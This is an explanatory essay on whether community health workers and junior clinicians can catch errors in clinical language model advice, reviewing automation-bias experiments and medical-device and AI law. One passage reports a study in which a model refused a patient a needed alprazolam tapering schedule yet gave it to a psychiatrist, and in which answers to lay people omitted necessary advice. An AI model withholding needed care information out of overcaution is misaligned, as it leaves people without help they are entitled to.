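# Can less-trained health workers catch the errors of clinical language models?

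## Who checks the advice, what they must catch, and how catching is measured

A clinical language model is a computer system that uses ordinary language to answer medical questions, such as what might cause a rash, how much of a drug to give, or whether a feverish child can stay at home. It is a kind of large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text, and like every LLM it sometimes gives wrong answers. The usual safeguard is a health worker who reads the advice before it affects a patient and, ideally, catches any errors. Developers rely on this check, and the laws on medical devices and AI also rely on it in various ways.

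In a well-staffed hospital, a doctor reviews the model's advice. But the case for these tools is strongest where doctors are scarce, because the alternative may be no advice at all. The reviewer there is often a community health worker (CHW), a local person with weeks or months of training and no clinical degree. CHWs consult the model because they do not know the answer, and the same gap in knowledge makes it hard for them to recognise a bad one.

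India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), CHWs who each serve about 1,000 people. Their supervisors, the auxiliary nurse-midwives (ANMs), have more training but are an unreliable second check. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) point out in *ASHABot* that one ANM supervises ASHAs in several villages and is hard to reach, that she may not know the answer either, and that ASHAs hesitate to raise subjects such as sexual health. Other countries put people with longer training in the same position.

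| Worker | Country | Training | Usual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASHA | India | 3–4 weeks at the start | Home visits, advice on pregnancy and child health |
| Auxiliary nurse-midwife (ANM) | India | 18 months | Supervises ASHAs |
| Community health extension worker (CHEW) | Nigeria | Three-year diploma | Often the main clinician in a public clinic |
| Clinical officer | Kenya | Three-year diploma | Diagnoses and prescribes |
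| Physician | All | Medical degree, commonly five or six years, then supervised practice | Full clinical responsibility |

### Three errors and what it takes to notice them

Suppose a model recommends a 500 mg paracetamol tablet four times a day for a child who weighs 10 kg. The usual dose is 10 to 15 mg per kilogram, so the child should get at most 150 mg at a time, and the recommended dose is more than three times that. To notice the error, the worker needs the dose per kilogram, the child's weight and the habit of multiplying them. Wrong doses are probably the easiest kind of error to check, because the worker can compare the number on the screen with a printed table.

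A missed danger sign is harder to catch. Danger signs are symptoms or findings that require urgent referral under a guideline. Suppose a mother reports that her two-year-old has had a fever for two days and had convulsions this morning. The model advises a malaria test and, if it is positive, tablets. That is reasonable for a fever, but the convulsions mean the child should go to hospital, and the advice omits this. To catch the error, the worker has to know that convulsions require referral regardless of the other findings.

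Another kind of error is false reassurance, advice that a patient can safely wait when she needs care. Suppose a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant has a headache and blurred vision, and the model suggests rest, water and another visit if she feels no better in a few days. Her symptoms could mean pre-eclampsia, a potentially fatal disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Rest and water won't harm her, so to object, the worker must think of a disease the advice doesn't mention and be sure enough of it to overrule advice that sounds calm and plausible.

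The wrong dose is an error of commission, because acting on the advice causes the harm, while the missed convulsions are an error of omission, because the harm comes from something the advice left out. False reassurance is partly both, since "wait a few days" is an instruction but the missing referral harms the patient. Researchers use "omission" in two ways. In studies of alert systems, such as *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), it means that the user overlooks a problem because the computer did not flag it. In tests of LLMs, it means that something is missing from the model's advice. A missing referral harms the patient only if the reviewer also fails to supply it.

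### How often models leave something out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count of such errors in *First, do NOHARM*. They built NOHARM, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases), from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties and rewrote them to protect the patients. They then made ten variants of each, with changes that should not alter the right answer, for 1,100 tasks in all. Across the cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, and three physicians independently rated from 1 to 9 whether each belonged in the answer. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as a commission. An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe.

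The team's main analysis in the mid-2026 version covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Severe errors appeared in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of them were omissions. In an earlier version, with 31 models and 100 cases, omissions made up 76.6% of all errors, so the proportion has stayed similar across generations of models. The proportion was higher among weaker models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and that a tool from Doximity came first, though its rival OpenEvidence disputes the score.

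The automatic grader behind those percentages was strict, and often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a colleague to spell out. Wu and colleagues say that the rates describe this set of cases and should not be read as rates of injury in practice. The cases were also very different from those in a village, since they were puzzling outpatient problems from a rich American hospital system, written up by doctors. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any LLM tested. For a CHW with nobody to ask, doing nothing may be the more relevant baseline.

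Still, if most severe errors are omissions, most of what a reviewer has to catch is missing from the advice. She can see a wrong dose and question it, but if an answer leaves out a referral, she can check every sentence, find each one correct, and still think the answer is complete. To find the gap, she has to work out for herself what the advice should have contained, which is the task she wanted help with.

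Lyell and colleagues measured how a missing warning affects people with considerably more training. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for invented patients on a simulated system (conventional software, years before LLMs). Each case contained one serious prescribing error. The students missed the error in 49.1% of cases with no computer checks, and in 8.3% when the system correctly flagged it. When the system was running but failed to flag the error, they missed it in 77.8% of cases, even though they could open a drug reference with one click and the researchers had warned them that the alerts were sometimes wrong. The faulty system also raised a false alarm about a safe drug in each case, which may have drawn attention away from the real error. Even so, the students seem to have taken the lack of an alert to mean that the prescription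 was safe.

Trained graders can miss omissions too. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, on 60 difficult scenarios. Two AI graders scored the answers with access to a reference answer, one following a detailed protocol written by a physician and the other using a simpler rubric. Of 551 answers in which the first grader found harm from omission, the second found none in 477. Two physicians who applied the simpler rubric agreed with its AI grader about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the rubric, which treats a refusal as nearly harmless if it points the user towards help. Community health workers have neither a protocol nor a reference answer to check a model's advice against.

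The same study suggests that what a model leaves out depends on who seems to be asking. Claude Opus declined to give a tapering schedule in all five graded attempts when a patient with ten days of alprazolam left asked how to taper safely, but gave one every time when a psychiatrist asked about the same situation. Across models, the share of necessary actions covered, among those that safety training tends to discourage, was 13.1 percentage points lower in answers to lay people. Gringras picked scenarios that would provoke a conflict between safety training and necessary advice, and compared only patients with doctors. It is unclear how models would treat a village health worker's question, but she may get the less complete answer if she writes like a patient.

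### Automation bias

Psychologists call the students' mistake automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it among airline pilots in computerised cockpits, and described it as using automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". In one set of trials, reported in Aviation Today (2000), pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the display showed a false engine fire warning. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, even though researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

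*Automation* compared people doing the same tasks with and without a computer aid, and traced the missed events to the presence of the aid rather than to general carelessness. People did modestly better with the aid whenever it was right, which is why nobody removed it.

Early medical studies found a similar effect, though a smaller one than the cockpit story would suggest. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) pooled four experiments, three on computer readings of heart tracings (ECGs) and one on nurses checking drug orders. Clinicians who saw an incorrect computer output made the corresponding mistake 54% of the time, compared with 42% for clinicians who did not see it. Bad advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The figure is now mostly of historical interest because it rests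 on fewer than 900 decisions and on software that printed short fixed statements, whereas an LLM writes fluent paragraphs supporting its conclusion. The review *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that such language makes the bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

Another review, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, mentions reports that the bias is strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal. If that carries over to LLMs, false reassurance is the error reviewers are most likely to let through.

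### Flagging, following and harm

Studies of reviewers tend to report that people "caught" or "missed" errors, but they measure this in several ways. Some researchers record whether the worker flagged the advice as wrong, and others record whether she followed it. The results can differ. A worker may doubt a dose but give it anyway because she assumes the computer is right, or she may not notice that the advice is bad but fail to follow it because the clinic has run out of the drug.

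Harm to the patient is a separate outcome from following wrong advice, since not every patient who takes an unnecessary drug comes to harm. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted false computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Unnecessary heart drugs or blood thinners followed in 10%. Experiments with vignettes (written cases in place of real patients) can measure whether health workers flag or follow wrong advice, but not whether it harms patients.

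For following, two formulas are useful. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that a person follows:

Overreliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice given

Calibrated trust also takes account of the good advice:

Calibrated trust = (correct advice followed ÷ all correct advice given) − overreliance

A perfect reviewer scores 1 on calibrated trust. Reviewers who follow all of the advice, or none of it, score 0 because they don't distinguish good advice from bad.

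Goddard noticed in the older studies that overreliance also counts people who would have made the same mistake unaided. A stricter measure is the negative consultation, in which someone has the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. Goddard found rates of 6% to 11% of cases in four studies. More recently, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reported about 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Such figures are not comparable with an overreliance of 60%, because Goddard's percentages are shares of all cases, while overreliance is a share of the wrong advice only.

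### A worked example

In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 consultations, the model gives harmful advice in 80 and sound advice in 920. The 8% rate is plausible, since *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. A trusting reviewer who follows 60% of the harmful advice lets 48 cases through. A cautious reviewer who follows 20% lets 16 through, and so is three times as safe if only overreliance is counted.

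But cautious reviewers also reject good advice. Suppose the trusting reviewer follows 95% of the sound advice and the cautious one follows 70%. Suppose also that a third reviewer follows only 20% of the model's advice, whether or not it is sound.

| Reviewer | Harmful advice followed (of 80) | Sound advice rejected (of 920) | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 48 | 46 | 0.35 |
| Cautious | 16 | 276 | 0.50 |
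| Suspicious of everything | 16 | 736 | 0 |

The cautious and suspicious reviewers have the same overreliance, but only one of them shows any skill. Calibrated trust distinguishes them, but it does not settle whether the cautious reviewer is better for patients than the trusting one. Compared with the trusting reviewer, she prevents 32 more harmful decisions and rejects 230 more pieces of sound advice. If more than about one in seven of those rejections seriously harms a patient, for example because a referral never happens, her caution does more harm than good. Few rejections will do such harm if she can call a doctor, but many might if she has only her own judgement to replace the advice.

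Doctors also reject sound advice. In a randomised trial by Wu and colleagues in April 2026, 101 American physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases, some of them with GPT-5.4 to consult. Plans written with the model were better, but the physicians left out many of its appropriate recommendations. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the advice the model gave them.

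If a better model halves the harmful advice, from 80 cases to 40, and the cautious reviewer stays as watchful as before, only 8 get through. But several of the studies that Goddard reviewed found more complacency with highly reliable systems than with less reliable ones. If months of good answers raise the cautious reviewer's overreliance from 20% to 60%, 24 harmful cases get through, more than the 16 under the worse model. The trusting reviewer was already letting 48 through, so she lets fewer through with the better model even if she stops checking, because it produces only 40.

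If the cautious reviewer also starts to follow 95% of the sound advice, she rejects 48 pieces of it instead of 276. If one in seven of those rejections leads to serious harm, her patients are much better off overall, despite her lapse.

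## The qualified reviewer assumed by medical-device and AI law

The trusting reviewer and the cautious one stop very different amounts of bad advice, but the main laws on clinical software treat them the same. The legal test is whether a suitable person is there to review the advice, and suitability is defined by licence, training or job. None of the rules below requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

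### United States: software a professional can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016, Congress exempted programs that meet four criteria. The program must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with medical information, and its recommendations must go to a health care professional. Fourth, the developer must intend that the professional can "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and so does not "rely primarily" on them. A program that meets all four is not a device, so its developer does not need FDA device review before selling it, and the professional's check in effect replaces the FDA's.

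The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, explains how the agency reads these words. It recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, explain in plain language how the software works and how they validated it, and show the user what is unknown about the patient, such as missing data. The guidance is not binding, so developers may use other methods. The FDA does not extend the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice.

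The reviewer needs training as well as time. In its examples of acceptable software, the FDA writes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the advice. Developers don't have to verify this assumption. They "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but the agency sets no pass mark for noticing wrong advice.

The fourth criterion is also better suited to catching wrong recommendations than missing ones, because a professional can review the basis of a recommendation the software makes, but a missing referral has no basis to review. In the case of the feverish child who had convulsions, if the tool displays the malaria guideline it used, the worker can confirm that the guideline supports a test and tablets. She will learn that convulsions require referral only if the tool also shows her the page that says so. The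 FDA discusses automation bias, including errors of omission, but mainly concludes that urgent decisions are unsuitable. Access to the right information was not enough for the Australian students, who missed unflagged prescribing errors even though they could open a drug reference with one click.

The January revision made it harder for reviewers to consider alternatives to the software's recommendation. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reported that the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. The agency limits this to situations where only one option is clinically appropriate, and it still expects a professional to review and finalise the result. But a reviewer given a single answer has no list of options to compare, so she has to think of alternatives herself, including when the developer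 wrongly believed there were none.

The FDA defines a health care professional as a person whom a state or another public authority has licensed, registered or certified to provide care. Its examples, which include physicians, licensed practical nurses and technologists, do not include community health workers (CHWs), but they end with a catch-all for other practitioners. A Kenyan clinical officer or a Nigerian community health extension worker, who registers with a national board, would probably fit the definition if the FDA accepted a foreign board. An accredited social health activist (ASHA) in India, who has no clinical licence, probably would not. Some American states, including Texas, certify CHWs, but it is debatable whether a certificate for outreach and health education authorises someone to "administer health care".

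The answer has an odd consequence. Software that advises people who are not professionals remains a device, so a chatbot for uncertified workers stays within the FDA's remit, although the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. If a state then certified the same workers after a short course, the developer could argue that the chatbot was now exempt. The workers might be no better at spotting a wrong dose than before. (All this concerns products for the American market. The FDA does not regulate a chatbot that an Indian charity builds and uses in India.)

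### European Union: competence, training and authority

The EU's AI Act covers the person doing the checking in more detail. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text as amended in July 2026. The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices containing AI if an independent body must assess them before sale.

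Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell the system, to design it so that people can oversee it "effectively". Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine did so just after hearing a reminder about the other indicators.

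Article 26 requires deployers, meaning organisations that use the system, such as a hospital or a health ministry, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Of these texts, it comes closest to addressing the less-trained reviewer. On a strict reading, a clinic could not count a CHW as its safeguard against wrong doses if she had never learned to calculate a dose, but on a looser reading, half a day's instruction on the app might be enough. The article specifies no qualification or hours of training, so the deployer first decides what is "necessary", and a regulator or court may later disagree.

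Article 9 also requires providers to give "due consideration" to the experience, education and training they can expect of users, and to the setting. A company selling to clinics run by nurses should therefore not design for specialists. Providers must also test the system before sale, against measures chosen in advance. Those tests concern the system's performance, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to plant wrong advice and count how often the overseers catch it. Technical standards, which a European committee is still writing, could fill this gap. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), providers that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply.

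The Act does not require a second person to check a system's clinical advice. It is stricter about facial recognition and similar systems that identify people at a distance. Two competent and trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

Most of these duties do not apply yet:

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
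| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | February 2025, in a weaker form since the 2026 changes |
| Design for effective oversight (Article 14) | Providers | 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| Assign competent, trained reviewers (Article 26) | Deployers | 2 August 2028 for medical devices |

The last two duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. These include systems for triaging emergency patients. Both dates result from a postponement that the Council and the European Parliament agreed in May 2026.

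Article 4, the one duty already in force, has become weaker. It used to require organisations to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level" in any individual. AI literacy is also different from clinical knowledge, so a nurse might learn on an AI literacy course that chatbots invent facts and still not know that blurred vision late in pregnancy is a danger sign.

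The requirements due in 2028 may still change. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a December 2025 proposal by the European Commission to exempt AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements. The Council and Parliament declined to include this exemption when they amended the AI Act, and medical devices remain within the Act's full scope, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But the amended Act lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. Article 26 is not among them, so hospitals would still have to choose competent reviewers even if the Commission reduced manufacturers' oversight duties.

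Parliament planned to vote in December 2026 on a separate reform of the device rules, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German technical inspection bodies, warns that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk depends largely on the provider's stated purpose, and a company that sells a general chatbot has not offered it as a medical device. If a clinic changes that purpose, for instance by setting the chatbot up to diagnose its patients, Article 25 can make the clinic the provider, with all the duties of a manufacturer, which a small clinic is unlikely to be ready for. The Act also covers only systems sold or used in the EU, or whose output people use there, so it does not protect a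 clinical officer in Nairobi.

### The World Health Organization and India

Countries without detailed rules of their own can look to the World Health Organization (WHO). Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, companies and health services about large multimodal models, which are LLMs that can also handle material such as images. According to Becaris Publishing, a medical publisher, WHO lists automation bias as a risk for both professionals and patients because it can affect whether they identify errors and which decisions they hand over to the machine.

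WHO places some of the responsibility on deployers, meaning whoever introduces the model. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, deployers should use the information developers give them to avoid using a model in an inappropriate setting. The summary's examples concern the model, such as biased training data or a poor fit with the local context. A health ministry could reasonably apply the same reasoning to its staff, and decide that a village where nobody can recognise a missed danger sign is an inappropriate setting for unsupervised advice. WHO also recommends that independent auditors examine widely used models after release. These recommendations aren't binding unless governments turn them into law, so for now they don't require any developer or clinic to test a reviewer.

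India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, which the health ministry published in 2020, are clearer about who the reviewer should be. They bar AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing medicines. AI may support a registered medical practitioner, but that doctor must give the final advice or prescription directly to the patient. The guidelines also require doctors who practise telemedicine to take an online course, but the course is about remote consultation, and completing it does not show that a doctor can recognise wrong advice from an AI.

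The rule fits poorly with the way a CHW would use a chatbot. An ASHA asks a question, reads the answer and passes it on to a mother in her own words. No doctor has counselled the mother, and neither has the platform, at least not directly. Counselling mothers is part of the ASHA's job, so it would be strange to read the guidelines as forbidding it. But if they permit it, the answer reaches the mother without the qualified reviewer they assume, and they don't specify what training should make up for the doctor's absence.

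### Who answers for the error

There are good reasons for these rules. If a model's advice went straight into treatment, it could be hard to establish who had made the decision, and a worker who saw a mistake might have no right to stop it. A named reviewer with authority to override the model can act on facts that nobody entered into the system, such as that a child is limp or that the family has already tried the recommended drug. The European rule also requires the reviewer's employer to assign oversight only to people with the necessary competence.

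The objection is that a right to override is of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it, and that it may leave her with the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if she had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

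Suppose the model advises the pregnant woman with a headache and blurred vision to rest, the CHW agrees, and the woman has a seizure two days later. The developer can point to a label stating that a health worker must review all advice, and the clinic can point to a log showing that the worker pressed "accept". Both would be telling the truth, and the worker would be left to explain her decision, with only a few weeks of training that may never have covered pre-eclampsia. The rules above don't settle who would be liable, which depends on each country's courts. But mandatory human review creates a record of the worker's decision, and that record is easier to use against her than an omission is to use against the developer.

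Fear of blame could also affect patients, because a worker who expects trouble for following bad advice has a reason to refer everyone. That may be a reasonable precaution where the hospital is near, but if it is a day's journey away, some families won't go, and those who do may lose wages or fill beds that sicker patients need.

This objection is stronger against the American exemption than against Article 26. The FDA only expects the professional to be trained, whereas European deployers will have to assign people who are competent. But a clinic can accept a certificate or job title as proof of competence, and trials have found that fully qualified doctors also follow wrong advice from chatbots. The developer or health ministry could get better evidence by testing a sample of the intended workers before introducing a tool. It could give them written cases, a known share of which contain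 wrong advice, and publish measures of both overreliance and calibrated trust. If the workers followed most of the wrong advice, the ministry could not count their review as a safeguard, and it could hardly argue after an injury that the worker should have known better.

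## Junior and senior clinicians shown the same wrong suggestions

A certificate or job title is good evidence of competence only if training makes people better at catching a model's errors. The most direct test is to show junior and senior clinicians the same wrong suggestions and compare their responses. Researchers have done this in several experiments, mostly with doctors who read images or reports of images, and the results differ on how much seniority helps.

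### Wrong suggestions in breast imaging

The best-known experiment was about reading mammograms and did not involve a language model. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI system. The AI was simulated, which let the researchers decide which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten suggestions were right, which may have built some trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

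With correct suggestions, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers rated 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of the scans correctly. Their accuracy fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience therefore made little difference until the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most senior readers got more than half of the scans wrong. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), that group had more than 15 years of experience on average. It had only five members, compared with 11 in each of the other groups, so the 45.5% is a rough figure.

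Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which in practice would lead to unnecessary tests. False reassurance has a large effect on radiologists too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked less at the cancers, which limits how much their experience can help.

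A more recent study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), used estimates from an LLM to test 20 radiology residents, doctors training to be specialists. Ten were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, wrote 15 invented cases as text reports, and two radiologists checked and edited them. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate at least 33 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw one version of each case, rated it on BI-RADS and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a return to yearly screening.

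Early-stage residents chose the right plan 77.3% of the time with sensible estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. The gap was widest in the cases that matter most, when the patient had cancer and the estimate was too low. Early-stage residents chose the right plan in 12 of these 25 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was sensible. Advanced residents chose correctly in 24 of 25 despite the low estimate.

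The researchers report an odds ratio of 0.09 for the effect of training, meaning that an advanced resident's odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth of an early-stage resident's. For example, if early-stage residents followed half of the wrong estimates, advanced residents would follow about 8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.30, which in the same example means about 3% to 23%. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly solid in this group, but its size looks uncertain.

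There are other reasons to be cautious about the 0.09. It compares ten juniors with ten seniors, so one or two unusually trusting juniors could change it substantially. The regression lists 300 observations, but a resident could follow a wrong estimate in only 150 of them, and it is unclear how the model handled the rest. The paper also gives the upper limit as 0.28 in one place and 0.30 in another. Finally, every senior had done the breast rotation, so the study can't separate the effect of years of practice from that of teaching in this particular task. It would be better news for health ministries if the teaching explained the difference, because a few months of targeted teaching costs much less than four years of residency.

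### What the doctors would have done alone

Neither of these breast-imaging experiments measured how well the same readers did without a suggestion, so the drops in accuracy combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. An early-stage resident who chose the right plan when shown a sensible estimate may also have been following that estimate.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors, who had to decide whether each ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which pointed to the wrong diagnosis for three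 of the photographs.

| Experiment | Readers | Correct in the comparison condition | Correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues (compared with correct suggestions) | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues (compared with sensible estimates) | Residents, years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
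| | Residents, years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Hedman and colleagues (compared with no AI, same three photographs) | Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| | Up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% |
| | 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| | 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

In the Swedish experiment, accuracy fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in every group, and it fell most among the doctors with the longest experience. Yet Hedman and colleagues write that the wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors. They base this on an index of automation bias, in which a value above 1 is supposed to mean that the AI misleads people. The index was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for the most experienced group.

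The index is the number of correct answers that participants abandoned divided by the number they kept. On the three photographs with wrong suggestions, participants started with a correct answer 322 times. They abandoned it 174 times and kept it 148 times, which gives an index of 1.2 for the whole sample. The most experienced doctors' index of 0.9 means that they abandoned about 47% of their correct answers, compared with about 58% for the students. The wrong suggestions clearly misled these doctors too, though somewhat less often.

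The experienced doctors' larger advantage was that they knew more to begin with. They were right on 56% of these photographs before seeing the suggestions, compared with 35% for the students. They also made better use of good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 48% for the students. Their trust was therefore better calibrated both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The comparison of wrong advice rests on only three photographs, which were harder than the others, so the exact percentages would probably change with a different set.

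On those three photographs, the participants' accuracy fell from 41% to 25% after they saw the wrong suggestions, but their average confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6. A clinic that asked for a second opinion only when the reviewer felt unsure would have missed many of the resulting errors.

### Errors in written answers

A rating or percentage gives a reader little to dispute. The reasons and sources in an LLM's answer could help a knowledgeable reviewer find an error, or could make the error more convincing.

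Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found signs of both. Their 46 participants were physicians working in dermatology. All but three had finished specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience since then. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from a tool built on Llama-4 Scout, an openly available model, with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with gains at every level of experience.

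On 48 occasions a physician had the right answer and the tool had the wrong one. The physicians kept their answer 31 times (64.6%). They kept it 23 times out of 25 when they judged that none of the passages supported the tool's answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not vary the passages on purpose, so part of this difference may arise because physicians who already found the tool's answer convincing judged its sources more generously. Forty-eight occasions are too few to divide by seniority, but the group as a whole was senior and still gave up about a third of its correct answers.

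Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recruited 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels from recent residency graduates to consultant haematologists. Each diagnosed five real cases, first alone, then with a list of ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and then with the model's reasoning as well. The two groups without specialist training in blood diseases improved significantly, but the specialists did not. After the doctors saw the list, the differences between the levels were no longer statistically significant.

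This looks like good news for less-trained workers, but it also means that the juniors' good results depended on the list. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the doctors' answers were far more likely to stay the same or get worse (odds ratio 45.9), and reading the model's reasoning did not help. That odds ratio overstates how much the model misled doctors, because it counts those who got no help together with those who abandoned a good diagnosis. Its confidence interval runs from about 6 to almost 5,900, and Yu and colleagues do not break the effect down by seniority.

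Help from an LLM does not always close the gap between less and more senior physicians. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones, so the gap only narrowed from 17 to 14 percentage points.

A pilot at the New York hospital system NYU Langone comes closer to everyday checking of text. An LLM drafted summaries of 100 hospital stays. Physicians changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of text that colleagues had written, which *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* interprets as a sign of higher quality. But Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents did the editing, and that the senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more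 inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. So the residents may have changed less of the LLM's text partly because they trusted polished writing. This doesn't prove that the seniors were better at spotting errors, because they were reviewing summaries, while the residents had to produce usable ones.

Reviewers at every level can at least tell when a machine wrote the text. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared answers to real questions about drug treatment, beginners identified the chatbot's answers in 69 of 70 cases, and advanced and expert evaluators did so in all 70. But recognising machine-written text is much easier than noticing a wrong dose. None of the experiments above compared nurses with doctors, or juniors with seniors, on a planted wrong dose. This is a guess, but the seniority gap might be smaller for doses because they are easier to check.

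### Knowledge, confidence and habit

Experienced clinicians might resist wrong advice because they know more, because they trust their own judgement, or because they routinely look at the case themselves first. The reason matters for training because a course can teach facts in a week, but confidence and habits usually take longer to build, and confidence without knowledge could make a reviewer worse at catching errors.

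The eardrum experiment suggests that knowledge explains much of the gap between junior and senior doctors, since the seniors' biggest advantage was there before they saw any advice. But knowledge can't explain all of it. In the study of radiology residents, some participants put a case in the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong risk estimate, then chose the plan that fitted the estimate anyway. This happened in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees were handing responsibility for the decision to the AI.

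The residents also rated their trust in each estimate from 1 to 5. The median rating for wrong estimates was 1 among the seniors and 3 among the juniors. The juniors gave correct estimates a 4, so they seem to have sensed that something was off about the wrong ones without being sure enough to overrule them.

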